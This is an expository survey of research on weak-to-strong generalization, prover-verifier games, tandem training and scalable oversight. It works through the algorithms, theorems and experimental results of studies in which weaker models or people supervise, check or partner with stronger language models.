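# Training strong AI models to work with much weaker collaborators

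## Strong models, weaker collaborators, and three roles for the weaker one

A language model produces text by predicting one token (a word or part of a word) after another. Language models differ widely in ability, and a capable one often has to work with a weaker collaborator, either a person who must approve its output or a smaller, cheaper model that handles part of the job. Researchers study how the capable model can learn from the weaker collaborator, submit to its checks, or share a task with it. "Strong" and "weak" describe the collaborators' relative ability on the task at hand, so the strong model in one experiment can be the weak model in the next.

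*Tandem Training for Language Models* (West, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a made-up example. A person and a reasoning model are working together to prove that the whole numbers from 1 to n add up to n(n+1)/2. The model starts by defining a generating function, A(x) = Σ k·xᵏ, a power series whose coefficients are the sequence 1, 2, 3, … This is a sound start, because the series equals x/(1−x)², dividing by another (1−x) turns the coefficients into running totals, and the coefficient of xⁿ in x/(1−x)³ is n(n+1)/2. But a collaborator who has never met generating functions can neither write the next line nor tell whether the model's next line is right. The same collaborator might well manage a proof by induction, which checks that the formula gives 1 for n = 1, then shows that if it holds for n it also holds for n + 1, because n(n+1)/2 + (n+1) = (n+1)(n+2)/2.

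Both proofs are correct, and for a model working alone the choice hardly matters. It does matter in medicine, one of West and colleagues' examples, where a doctor may have to make the final decision on a diagnosis that a model proposed. *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Jiao, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) notes that a system that drives better than the person it assists can still be unsafe if that person cannot anticipate what it will do.

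### How a model learns from labels and from rewards

Developers first train a language model on a very large body of text, which is called pretraining. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of chosen examples. A labeled example pairs an input with the output the model should give, such as a proof with the label "correct". Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, to make the label more probable given the input. If the labels contain mistakes, the model may learn those too.

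In reinforcement learning, a system tries something, receives a number called a reward, and shifts towards whatever received more, without being given an answer to copy. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains this with a thermostat that gets a reward of 1 when the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. At first it switches the heater on and off at random, but over many attempts it settles on switching it on when the room is cold and off when the room is warm. The policy is the rule that turns the state of the room into an action. For a language model, the policy is the model itself, which assigns probabilities to the possible responses to a prompt. A rollout is one complete attempt, such as a full solution to a maths problem, and usually receives a single reward.

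In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the model's final answer and sets the reward. *Tulu 3* (2024), an openly published recipe for training language models after pretraining, introduced the name. If the task is to add the numbers from 1 to 100, the program gives a reward of 1 when the model's last line matches 5,050 and 0 otherwise.

A reward of 1 says little by itself, since the problem may have been easy. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm that Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *DeepSeekMath*, therefore scores each rollout against others for the same prompt. The model writes a group of solutions (64 per question in their experiments), and each solution receives an "advantage":

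A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Training raises the probability of tokens in rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of tokens in rollouts with a negative one. Clipping limits the incentive to move those probabilities far in one round. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (2025), the group average replaces the separate value function that older methods trained to estimate a baseline.

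The formula also shows why training for solo success doesn't reward the model for choosing induction. Suppose it writes eight solutions to the sum-to-100 problem, four with generating functions and four by induction. If all eight reach 5,050, every reward equals the mean, and the group provides no training signal. Now suppose one of the induction solutions contains an arithmetic slip and fails. The mean falls to 7/8, each correct solution gets an advantage of about 0.38, and the failed one gets about −2.65. The advantages total +1.51 for the generating-function solutions and −1.51 for the induction solutions, so the update favours generating functions. If the slip were in a generating-function solution instead, the update would favour induction. Neither update depends on whether a collaborator could have continued the work. Jiao and colleagues make the same complaint about RLVR in general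 and cite reports of models that drift into mixed languages and private shorthand.

Many training runs include a KL penalty, which discourages any drift in the model's token probabilities away from those of a reference model, usually a saved copy from the start of training. The penalty is based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ P(x)·log(P(x)/Q(x)), where P is the trained model's distribution and Q is the reference model's. Training multiplies the divergence by a coefficient (0.04 in *DeepSeekMath*) and subtracts the result from the objective. As a simplified example, the choice of a proof's opening could be a single token. If the reference model chooses induction and generating functions equally often, and the trained model now picks generating functions 90% of the time, the divergence is 0.9·ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1·ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. The penalty would slow the move away from induction,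 but only because the reference model happened to use induction often. Some recent versions of GRPO omit the penalty, including the one in *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) and two 2025 variants cited in *Harder Is Better* (2026).

Distillation trains a student model on a teacher model's outputs. Usually the teacher is the stronger model and stays fixed. The student can learn from the teacher's full set of probabilities, known as soft targets, as well as from its chosen answers. A soft target might be "induction 70%, generating function 30%", whereas an ordinary label would name only induction. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) trained a speech model on 3% of the available data. It reached 44.5% test accuracy with ordinary labels and 57.0% with soft targets from a model trained on all the data. Ordinary training on the full set reached 58.9%.

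Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k sampled attempts at a problem is correct. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) estimates it by sampling n attempts and calculating how often a random draw of k from the n would include at least one correct attempt. If 3 of 10 attempts are correct, 35 of the 210 possible draws of four contain only failures, so the estimate of pass@4 is 1 − 35/210, or about 83%. A simpler method uses the 30% success rate of single attempts to compute the chance that four independent attempts all fail, which gives 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%. The paper showed that this simpler estimate is too low on average.

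### Teacher, checker, partner

If training a strong model for its own success doesn't teach it to produce work that a weaker collaborator can use, the training has to involve the weaker collaborator. Researchers have tried three roles for the collaborator, which differ in when it acts and which model changes as a result.

A teacher supplies labels before the strong model's fine-tuning begins. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) fine-tuned a small model on correct labels, used it to label new examples, and then fine-tuned a much larger model on those labels. The large model is trained to reproduce the small model's answers, right or wrong, and only the large model changes at this stage. The hope is that the large model already has the relevant knowledge from pretraining and that even flawed labels can bring it out. To measure this, Burns and colleagues take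 the performance gap between the small model and a large model trained on correct labels, and calculate the share of it that training on the small model's labels closes. They call this share the performance gap recovered.

A checker judges finished work. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) had a larger model, the prover, write solutions to grade-school maths problems. A smaller model, the verifier, estimated the correctness of each complete solution with a score from 0 to 1. The prover's reward combined this score with the true correctness of the answer, so the weaker model influenced the stronger one through the reward. Each round of training first updated the verifier by supervised learning on right and wrong solutions, then trained the prover by reinforcement learning against the updated verifier.

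A weaker model acting as a partner does part of the task. In tandem training, West and colleagues' method, a strong model and a weak one take random turns writing a single solution, which earns one reward when finished. The weak model influences training through the words it adds, which can help or ruin the solution, rather than through labels or scores. Its parameters are frozen, so only the strong model learns. Jiao and colleagues, who adapted the method to RLVR, also leave the weak model's tokens out of the update. Those tokens still affect whether the solution succeeds, but the strong model does not train to imitate them.

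The proof about the first n numbers shows how the three roles differ. A weak teacher might write induction proofs for the strong model to copy, or mark proofs as right or wrong. A weak checker would read the whole generating-function proof and give it a low score if it could not follow the argument, or a high one if the proof merely looked convincing. A weak partner would have to write the line after "define the generating function". If it cannot, the joint solution will probably fail, and the strong model will become less likely to open that way in future.

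The three roles also require different abilities from the weaker collaborator. A teacher has to produce answers, whereas a checker only has to recognise good ones. As Kirchner and colleagues point out, many proposals for overseeing strong models assume that recognising good answers is easier than producing them. Where this holds, a checker can be much weaker than the model it checks. A partner must be able to take the next step from wherever the strong model left off, but doesn't need to be able to solve the whole problem.

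Some uses of weak models fall outside these three roles. *Woodpecker Distillation* (2026) uses a weak model to disturb the strong model's reasoning partway through, then tests whether a local patch redirects the rest of the reasoning towards a correct answer. This is closest to the partner's role, since the weak model intervenes in unfinished work, but the purpose is to locate faults in the reasoning.

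### Small models in place of people

Much of this research prepares for AI systems that exceed the people who oversee them. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) explained in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* that no existing system broadly exceeded human abilities, so nobody could test directly whether a method for supervising one would work. Researchers usually get around this by using a small model in place of the person and a larger model, itself still short of the best human performance, in place of the future system. This preserves a gap in ability, whose effects they can then study. Work on all three roles relies on this substitution, which remains standard. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) adopts it in nearly the same terms as Burns and colleagues.

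The device is popular partly because it is convenient. Burns and colleagues note that it works with any pair of models and any task, and that experiments run quickly because they involve no human participants. Kirchner and colleagues add that researchers can vary the gap between the two models by changing how much computation goes into pretraining each, and observe how the results change, which would be hard to do with people.

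A small model may not resemble a person closely enough to stand in for one. Burns and colleagues name two ways in which their set-up may be too easy. First, a future model will probably have learned in detail how people behave, because pretraining data contains so much human writing, and it could slip into imitating its human supervisors, errors included. Today's large models may not have learned a small model's errors in this way, which would make those errors easier to avoid copying. Second, today's models have already seen examples of human-level performance in that same writing. Nothing comparable will exist for abilities beyond the human level, so these may be harder to bring out with weak labels.

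The experiments also differ from the problem they stand for in that they all use known correct answers, which will not be available on tasks that people cannot evaluate. Burns and colleagues used correct labels to train the weak teacher and to measure the student, Kirchner and colleagues used them to train both of their models, and West and colleagues used them to set the reward.

Bowman and colleagues used real people as the weaker collaborators. In their design, called sandwiching and taken from a proposal by Ajeya Cotra, the model knows more about the task than the participants but less than experts do. The participants try to get reliable work out of the model without expert help, and experts judge the result only at the end. In a simplified first trial, participants chatted with an unreliable assistant while answering exam questions from many specialist fields, or questions about a 5,000-word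 story with five minutes per question. Answer keys replaced the experts. Participants with the assistant scored about 10 percentage points higher than the assistant alone, and up to 36 points higher than they did unassisted.

The trial was small, with five participants per task and 100 questions each. In each group, one participant working without help scored far higher than the rest (84% against 57% on the exam questions) and higher than the model's best result. Bowman and colleagues left both out of the results because a participant who outperforms the model is not the weaker party.

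At least one study has directly tested on people whether a small model can stand in for them. Kirchner and colleagues gave their prover's solutions to human judges working under time limits, and found that training against a small verifier also made correct solutions easier for people to judge, which they describe as surprising. The result is good evidence for the substitution, but only in one role and on one kind of task, checking grade-school maths. West and colleagues' tandem experiments involved no human participants. Jiao and colleagues would like to train with partners matched to particular levels of human skill, but say the lack of general-purpose language models that accurately imitate those levels is holding this back.

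## Learning from a weaker teacher

Weak-to-strong generalisation occurs when a strong model (the student) trained on a weak model's labels performs better than the weak model (the teacher). This is not an obvious result, because training pushes the student towards the teacher's answers, and a student that reproduced them perfectly would repeat every mistake. Researchers have therefore tried to measure how far students outperform their teachers and to explain why they do.

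### The procedure and how to score it

Burns and colleagues, then at OpenAI, started this line of work in December 2023, and most later studies have copied their procedure. Researchers fine-tune a small model, the teacher, on correct labels, then train a larger model, the student, on the labels the teacher gives to new examples. They also fine-tune another copy of the large model on correct labels to estimate how well it can do the task without label errors. That copy's score is called the strong ceiling.

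The performance gap recovered (PGR) compares the scores of the teacher, the student and the ceiling model:

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

If the teacher scores 60%, the student 78% and the ceiling model 90%, the student has closed 18 points of a 30-point gap, so the PGR is 0.6. A PGR of 0 means the student did no better than its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means it matched the ceiling model despite learning from flawed labels. A negative PGR means the student did worse than its teacher.

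PGR measures how much of the gap between the teacher's accuracy and the ceiling the student closes, so two students with the same PGR can differ a lot in accuracy. Lang, Huang and Li (2026), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trained Qwen-14B, an openly available model with 14 billion parameters, to judge answers to science questions. With GPT-2 as the teacher, which scored 64.7%, the student reached 77.9%, against a ceiling of 93.4%. With a teacher that scored 83.8%, the student reached 88.1%. The PGR was about 0.45 both times, though the second student was about ten points more accurate. PGR also becomes unstable when the teacher is close to the ceiling, because a one-point difference can then be a large share of the gap.

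### Language tasks, chess puzzles and human preferences

Burns and colleagues used pretrained models that shared GPT-4's architecture and training data but varied in size. The largest took about ten million times as much computation to pretrain as the smallest. Their "GPT-2-level" teacher is a small model from this family, not GPT-2 itself. The experiments covered three types of task.

The language tasks came from 22 public datasets on subjects such as ethics, common sense and the sentiment of a text. The researchers turned them all into yes/no questions. For example, a multiple-choice science question became several items, each asking whether one answer was right. They balanced the items so that guessing would score 50%. Students recovered more than 20% of the gap even when the teacher was far smaller than the student, and the largest students often recovered more than half.

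In the chess task, a model read the moves leading to a puzzle position and had to write the best next move. The teacher trained on 50,000 puzzles and labeled another 50,000 for the student. PGR could exceed 40% when the two models were close in size, but it was near zero with the smallest teachers. For any given teacher, larger students recovered a smaller share of the gap, the opposite of the trend on the language tasks.

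The last task was reward modelling, where a model predicts which of two chatbot responses a human rater preferred. Such a model supplies the reward when developers train a chatbot by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The data came from the training of ChatGPT. Students usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%.

Students outperformed their teachers in nearly every pairing, but the margin was smallest on the task that used preference labels. That task is the closest to the real problem, because people would be supplying preference labels to a stronger model. Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary RLHF would probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work.

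A positive PGR also doesn't show that the weak labels improved the student. In chess, some students with much weaker teachers beat those teachers but scored below the same large model without fine-tuning. The comparison is unusually clear in chess because the pretraining data included game records, so the model could already attempt the puzzles before fine-tuning.

Burns and colleagues also checked how much the students copied their teachers. Suppose a teacher is right on 70% of questions and its student agrees with it on 85%. They can agree on correct answers for at most 70% of the questions, so the student must repeat the teacher's errors on at least 15%. In the experiments, agreement exceeded the teacher's accuracy on all three tasks, often by a wide margin. However, larger students copied fewer of the errors than smaller ones, even though they had more capacity to fit whatever labels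 they received.

Students copied their weaker teachers more as training went on. When the gap between the models was large, the student's accuracy often rose at first, then began to fall before the first pass through the data was complete. To measure how much accuracy was lost, the researchers used correct labels to choose the best point to stop. Compared with training to the end, this raised the PGR by 15 percentage points on the language tasks and by about 5 on reward modelling. Many students had therefore been better earlier in training, but this method can't be used in practice because the problem assumes that nobody has the correct labels.

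### Helping the student to disagree

If copied errors are the problem, one remedy is to give the student some licence to trust itself. Burns and colleagues did this with an auxiliary confidence loss. A loss is the quantity that training tries to make small, and theirs was:

L = (1 − α) · CE(f(x), f_w(x)) + α · CE(f(x), f̂_t(x))

Here x is a yes/no question, f(x) is the student's probability for "yes", and f_w(x) is the teacher's. CE is cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. For a student probability p and target q, it equals −q·ln(p) − (1−q)·ln(1−p), which is smallest when p equals q.

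The first term is ordinary training on the teacher's labels. In the second, f̂_t(x) is the student's own prediction, rounded up to 1 if above a threshold t and down to 0 otherwise, so this term pulls the student further towards whichever answer it already favours. The weight α, which sets the balance between the two terms, rises from 0 over the first fifth of training to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the rest. This gradual rise lets the student first learn the task from its teacher. The researchers reset t for every batch so that exactly half the predictions round up, because they knew that half the correct answers were "yes". They note that this technique is practical only for classification with few possible answers.

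The two terms together are equivalent to training on a single blended target, (1−α)·f_w(x) + α·f̂_t(x), where f_w(x) is the teacher's label and f̂_t(x) is the student's own prediction, set to 0 or 1 by a threshold. Suppose the teacher gives a correct induction proof 0.3, the student gives it 0.8, and the threshold is 0.5. Ordinary training would pull the student towards 0.3. With α at 0.75, the target becomes 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, so the student's prediction barely changes. With α at 0.5, the target is 0.65, which lowers the student's confidence but keeps it above the threshold. The arithmetic would be the same if the proof were wrong and the student had been fooled by it, so the method depends on the student being right more often than not when the two disagree.

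On the language tasks, the confidence loss usually worked better than ordinary training, though it did slightly worse when the student was small. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, it raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%, and the students repeated fewer of their teachers' mistakes.

Lang and colleagues later used the same loss to train open models, always with Qwen-14B as the student. Their datasets included SciQ, which contains science questions, BoolQ, which contains yes/no questions about a passage, and CosmosQA, which tests common-sense reading.

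| Teacher | Task | Teacher's accuracy | PGR, ordinary training | PGR, confidence loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | SciQ | 64.7% | 46% | 61% |
| GPT-2 | BoolQ | 64.9% | 4% | −11% |
| GPT-2 | CosmosQA | 67.2% | 21% | 27% |
| Qwen-1.8B | SciQ | 83.8% | 45% | 59% |
| Qwen-1.8B | BoolQ | 78.9% | 18% | 33% |
| Qwen-1.8B | CosmosQA | 79.1% | 21% | 21% |

The gains are much smaller than the jump to 80%, and on BoolQ with GPT-2 as the teacher, the confidence loss left the student worse than its teacher. With the better teacher, the loss nearly doubled the PGR on BoolQ. This conflicts with the earlier finding that the loss helps most when the gap between teacher and student is wide. One possible reason is that the student learned very little about BoolQ from GPT-2's labels (ordinary training recovered only 4% of the gap), so the confidence term reinforced poor guesses. Three datasets are too few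 to settle the question.

Burns and colleagues' other main remedy, bootstrapping, replaces one large step with several small ones. The weak model labels data for a slightly larger model, which then labels data for a larger one still, and so on up to the strongest. They tried it on chess, where students had learned less well as the gap between teacher and student widened. They used two intermediate models in total and a new set of 50,000 puzzles for each step. With bootstrapping, accuracy kept rising with the size of the final student instead of levelling off as before. Bootstrapping brought only small improvements on the language tasks and none on reward modelling. Neither result is surprising, because a wider gap had not lowered the PGR on those tasks.

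A round of extra training without preference labels did help reward modelling. Before showing the student the teacher's labels, the researchers trained it to predict the text of the conversations and responses, good and bad alike. This added roughly 10 to 20 points to the PGR, even measured against a ceiling model that had received the same extra training. Combined with the "cheating" choice of when to stop, it brought the PGR to between 30% and 40%.

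No remedy worked on every task. Burns and colleagues present the remedies as proofs of concept and would not recommend deploying them. They also acknowledge that they checked their methods against correct labels many times during development, which can make a method look better than it is. To limit this, they kept GPT-4 itself and about half of the language tasks out of those checks.

### How far the results carry over to human teachers

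Small models' errors may be harder to imitate than human errors, and pretraining on human text may already have supplied the answers. Burns and colleagues concede both disanalogies, and their data are relevant to both.

Larger students copied fewer of their teachers' errors, which suggests that those errors were hard for them to represent. In a separate experiment with different kinds of artificial error, students outperformed their teachers by more when the errors were harder to imitate. If human errors are easy for a strong model to imitate, the PGRs measured so far are too optimistic.

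The students probably had a head start from pretraining. Simple science questions like those in SciQ almost certainly appeared somewhere in GPT-4's training data, and the chess games in that data came from players rated at least 1800, a good club standard. On many of the language tasks, the largest models did about as well from a prompt with five worked examples as after fine-tuning, so they did not need a strong teacher to bring out what they already knew.

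Burns and colleagues offer some evidence that students can improve on their teachers without such a head start. They used AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, to teach models that had learned from images without category labels. These students did significantly better than AlexNet. The experiment removes the most direct form of leakage, but people easily classify everyday photographs, so it cannot show what happens beyond human ability. Burns and colleagues also suggest checking whether the results look similar when schoolchildren, instead of small models, supervise the strongest available system.

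### Why a student can beat its teacher

The usual explanation is that weak labels bring out knowledge the strong model already has. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur, 2024) formalizes part of this explanation. It proves that, under certain conditions, the student's improvement over its teacher is at least as large as their remaining disagreement after training.

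Their setting is simpler than that of the experiments above. The models output a number, and the error is the average squared difference from the correct number. The student's pretrained representation (the features it computes from an input) stays fixed, and fine-tuning adjusts only a final layer that combines those features.

For example, suppose a teacher scores two correct versions of the induction proof, which differ only in wording, on a scale from 0 (wrong) to 1 (correct). Both should score 1, but the wording of the second misleads the teacher, and it gives them 0.9 and 0.3. The student's features are identical for the two versions, so it must give both the same score, whatever final layer it learns. The single score that best fits 0.9 and 0.3 is their average, 0.6.

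The teacher's error is (0.1² + 0.7²)/2 = 0.25, while the student's is 0.4² = 0.16. The disagreement between them is 0.3² = 0.09, which equals the difference between their errors. The student did better because it could not reproduce the teacher's inconsistency.

For the general case, write w for the teacher's function, s for the trained student's and g for the correct one. Let d(f, g) be the average of (f(x) − g(x))² over inputs, and let V be the set of all functions the student could learn. The theorem needs two assumptions. The correct function g must belong to V, and V must be convex, which means that any weighted average of two functions in V is also in V. The possible linear final layers on a fixed representation form a convex set. Training on the teacher's labels, with enough data, finds the member of V closest to w, which mathematicians call the projection of w onto V. The theorem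 states:

d(s, g) ≤ d(w, g) − d(s, w)

In words, the student's error is at most the teacher's error minus their disagreement, which Charikar and colleagues call the misfit.

The proof starts by splitting the teacher's error at the student. Since g − w = (g − s) + (s − w), squaring and averaging gives

d(w, g) = d(s, g) + d(s, w) + 2c

where c is the average of (g(x) − s(x))·(s(x) − w(x)). If c is zero or positive, dropping it and rearranging gives the theorem.

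The number c cannot be negative. Moving a small fraction t of the way from the student s towards the correct function g gives a new function, which is also in V because s and g are in V and V is convex. Its distance from the teacher w is d(s, w) + 2tc + t²·d(s, g). This distance is at least d(s, w), because s is the member of V closest to the teacher, so 2tc + t²·d(s, g) ≥ 0. Dividing by t gives 2c + t·d(s, g) ≥ 0. If c were negative, this inequality would fail for small enough t.

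If the teacher's error is 0.20 and the student still disagrees with the teacher by 0.08 after training, the student's error is at most 0.12. We can easily measure the disagreement without knowing any correct answers, but we need them to measure the teacher's error. So on a task that nobody can evaluate, the theorem would give the minimum improvement over the teacher but not the student's final error.

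The theorem also makes the worry about imitation precise. The student gains from the part of the teacher's labels that it cannot fit. A student that could reproduce its teacher exactly would have zero disagreement with it and therefore no guaranteed improvement. A model that represents human errors in detail would come closer to this than the students in these experiments did.

### When the right answer is out of the student's reach

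The guarantee weakens if g lies outside V, so that no final layer could make the student correct. Suppose the second version of the proof contains a slip that makes it wrong, and the student's features don't register the slip. The right scores are now 1 and 0. The teacher's scores of 0.9 and 0.3 have an error of only 0.05. The student still gives both proofs 0.6, so its error is (0.4² + 0.6²)/2 = 0.26, about five times the teacher's. The disagreement is 0.09 as before, but this time the student has averaged away a real difference between the proofs. If we applied the theorem without checking that g lies in V, it would put the student's error at no more than 0.05 − 0.09 = −0.04, which is impossible for a squared error.

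The proof fails at the step from s towards g, because that step now leads out of V. It still works for a step towards the member of V nearest to g. Let ε be the distance d between that member and g. Accounting for the difference between them in the same algebra adds at most 2√(ε·d(s, w)) to the bound. With a teacher error of 0.20 and a disagreement of 0.08, an ε of 0.01 raises the limit on the student's error from 0.12 to about 0.18. An ε of 0.02 raises it to 0.20, the same as the teacher's error, so the student is no longer guaranteed to improve on the teacher. Charikar and colleagues prove a version in which the extra term is of order √ε, with further terms for training on a limited number of labels.

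In experiments by Charikar and colleagues, the theorem held closely on synthetic tasks and more loosely on real data. On the synthetic tasks, a small network taught a deeper one, and the student's improvement over its teacher almost exactly equalled the disagreement between them. The researchers then used small language-style models of molecules to teach a larger one to predict properties such as solubility. The improvement again tracked the disagreement, but on the solubility dataset the teacher's error minus the disagreement was negative for several teachers. For one teacher it was −0.89, while the student's actual error was 1.39. The researchers take the negative values as a sign that the extra error terms are too large to ignore.

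They also tried using the bound to choose among students trained by eight different teachers, picking the student for which the teacher's error minus the disagreement was smallest. This found the best student on two of the three molecular datasets. On the third, it picked a student with an error of about 5.0 when another had 3.8.

Disagreement can also mean that the student has done worse than its teacher. When Charikar and colleagues swapped the roles, so that the model with the better representation taught, disagreement measured how much the student had lost. The same reversal happened without a swap when they gave both networks very little pretraining data, because the deeper network learned the worse representation and did worse than its shallow teacher. In the theorem, the strong model is the one with the better representation of the task, which isn't necessarily the larger one.

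### Extensions to other losses and to learned features

The original theorem covers squared error, but most of the experiments by Burns and colleagues trained classifiers with cross-entropy. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the theorem to Bregman divergences, a family of measures that includes squared error and the KL divergence. The same geometric argument shows that the student's cross-entropy on the true task is lower than the teacher's by at least the KL divergence between student and teacher.

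The extension requires two changes to how the student trains. First, the theorem requires the student's predictions to be the first argument of the KL divergence, which is not symmetric; ordinary training puts the teacher's labels there. Second, the theorem requires a convex set of classifiers. Classifiers with an ordinary final layer do not form one, because averaging the probabilities from two such layers generally gives something that no single layer could produce. Mulgund and Pabbaraju therefore train a weighted mixture of k final layers, with an error term that shrinks in proportion to 1/√k.

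They tested this with k = 100, using GPT-2 to teach its three larger versions on four language datasets. Every student had a lower loss than its teacher, and larger students disagreed more with the teacher and performed better. Under the theorem, the improvement should be at least as large as the disagreement, apart from the error term, but it was consistently smaller. Mulgund and Pabbaraju traced much of this shortfall to the assumption that the student can represent the correct function, since even students trained on correct labels still had a substantial loss. When they scored teachers and students against the predictions of the best such student instead of the correct labels, improvement and disagreement matched closely. That supports the mathematics, but it also means the assumption failed on ordinary language tasks, at least when only the final layers could change.

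Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved a similar guarantee for a KL-based loss in regression. For classification, they showed without assuming convexity that the student's error differs from the teacher's by at most a constant times the square root of the disagreement between them. A student that ends up very close to its teacher therefore cannot be much better than it, yet ordinary training minimizes their disagreement.

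Yao and colleagues trained GPT-2 models to tell a harmless response from a rejected one. The smallest model, which scored 90.95%, was the teacher. As the larger students trained longer on its labels, their accuracy fell back towards the teacher's, and the largest student's fell below it. This does not contradict the misfit theorem, which assumes a fixed representation and a convex set of final layers. Neither these experiments nor the main experiments of Burns and colleagues met those conditions.

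*Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) gives an inequality that holds for any two models and any Bregman divergence, averaged over the different models that training might produce. To be this general, the inequality needs an additional error term, which can be large. For instance, if the same training process produces the student and teacher independently, they will still disagree, but neither will be better on average, so the error term must cancel the disagreement completely. Disagreement caused by chance variation in training is therefore not evidence of improvement.

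All these bounds compare a finished student with its teacher, but they don't address how training on weak labels changes the student internally. Burns and colleagues had a suggestive result on this. They used correct labels to train linear classifiers on the strong model's internal activations. Before the model was fine-tuned, these classifiers averaged 72% accuracy on a set of language tasks, compared with 82% for fine-tuning the whole model on correct labels. After they fine-tuned the model on weak labels, the same kind of classifier reached 78%. Training on flawed labels had made the correct answer easier to read from the model's features, which a theory that holds those features fixed cannot explain.

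*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) addresses this gap by deriving the student's features from the training process. Its strong model is a two-layer network that starts with prior knowledge and uses it to choose queries for the weak model. The network then learns from the answers over many steps of stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts it slightly after each small batch of examples. The analysis examines whether this training can draw out the features that matter for the weak model's task while preserving the student's other abilities. The network is much shallower than a modern language model, but its features can change during fine-tuning, as they did in the students that Burns and colleagues trained.

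## When weak supervision works and when it fails

Burns and colleagues found that the same training procedure closed most of the gap between teacher and ceiling on some tasks and almost none of it on others. Later studies have looked for the conditions that explain this difference. An obvious candidate is how much weaker the teacher is than the student.

### How much weaker the teacher is

*Co-Supervised Learning* (Liu and Alahi, 2024) tested this with images. The student was a large vision model pretrained without category labels, and the teacher was AlexNet, the 2012 classifier that Burns and colleagues had also used. Liu and Alahi retrained AlexNet's final layer for different numbers of steps to get teachers of different accuracy. The PGR was substantial when the teacher's accuracy was close to the student's ceiling of 74%, and fell steadily as the teachers got worse.

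The proposed remedy was to use several specialist teachers. The student first learns from a generalist. For each new image, the method then picks the specialist whose label is closest to the student's current guess and discards labels that look inconsistent with the student's predictions. On the same benchmark, this beat a single teacher by more than 15%, though it only works if the student's guesses are already good enough for the method to pick the right specialist.

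For language models, *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) found that a student with 7 billion parameters improved more with a 7-billion-parameter teacher than with a 1.5-billion one, which fits the result on images. But it also found that a 3-billion teacher helped a 7-billion student more than a 1.5-billion teacher helped a 3-billion student, although the sizes differ by a similar factor. The student's own ability therefore seems to matter too. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) tried smaller teachers during pretraining, with each model trained on 50 billion tokens. The smaller teachers improved larger students' predictions on unfamiliar kinds of text. On text like the training data, however, an 8-billion student did worse with every smaller teacher than with no teacher.

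A chess experiment in *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) shows that the size of the gap between teacher and student cannot fully explain whether weak supervision works. Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model that solved 6.9% of the test puzzles, taught the much larger Qwen3-14B. The student reached 38.1%, against a ceiling of 39.9% for a copy trained on correct moves, which is a PGR of about 0.95. In OLMo2, another open model family, the teacher solved 28.5% and the gap to the ceiling was narrower, but the largest student reached only 38.3% against a ceiling of 54.5%, a PGR of 0.38.

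### What the student already knows

How well weak supervision works depends heavily on the student's pretraining. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied this in RLVR, using weak rewards instead of weak labels from a teacher. They trained models from two open families, Qwen and Llama, on maths, science and graph problems. The Qwen models had stronger pretraining in maths and science than the Llama models, while graph problems are rare in pretraining data generally.

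In one set of experiments, the models trained on only eight problems. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's reward kept rising for about 300 steps, and over that time its accuracy on MATH-500, a standard set of maths problems, rose by 29.7 percentage points. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct came within 1% of its maximum reward after 55 steps, and its accuracy rose by 10.8 points. Rahman and colleagues conclude that the Llama model had largely memorised the answers.

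They also corrupted the rewards by replacing the correct answer to some problems with the model's own most common wrong answer. When up to 30% of the answers were wrong, most models learned about as well as with clean rewards. The Qwen models tolerated 70% in maths and science. The Llama models, and Qwen on graph problems, did worse when 50% or more of the answers were wrong. On maths, the Llama models' training reward hardly changed with the share of wrong answers, so they apparently fitted wrong answers as easily as right ones.

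Finally, they removed the correct answers and rewarded a model either for agreeing with the majority of its own attempts or for being confident. Majority voting produced lasting gains only in the Qwen models specialised in maths. On science problems, Qwen2.5-3B improved for a while, then collapsed after 500 steps as it converged on a single output, which guaranteed that its attempts agreed. Training collapsed every time they rewarded confidence. Other methods that rely on the student's own predictions, including the confidence loss, may carry the same risk.

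To explain why some models failed, Rahman and colleagues had another language model judge whether the reasoning in each solution supported its final answer, a property they call faithfulness. On maths, far fewer of Llama's correct answers than Qwen's were faithful. Llama's solutions were also more varied than Qwen's, so a lack of variety doesn't explain its failure. But on science problems nearly all the models' correct answers were faithful, and on graph problems Llama was about as faithful as Qwen. Variety among faithful solutions was the measure that identified the best learner in all three subjects. Faithfulness alone separated the models in just one subject, so the evidence that it explains the failures is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests.

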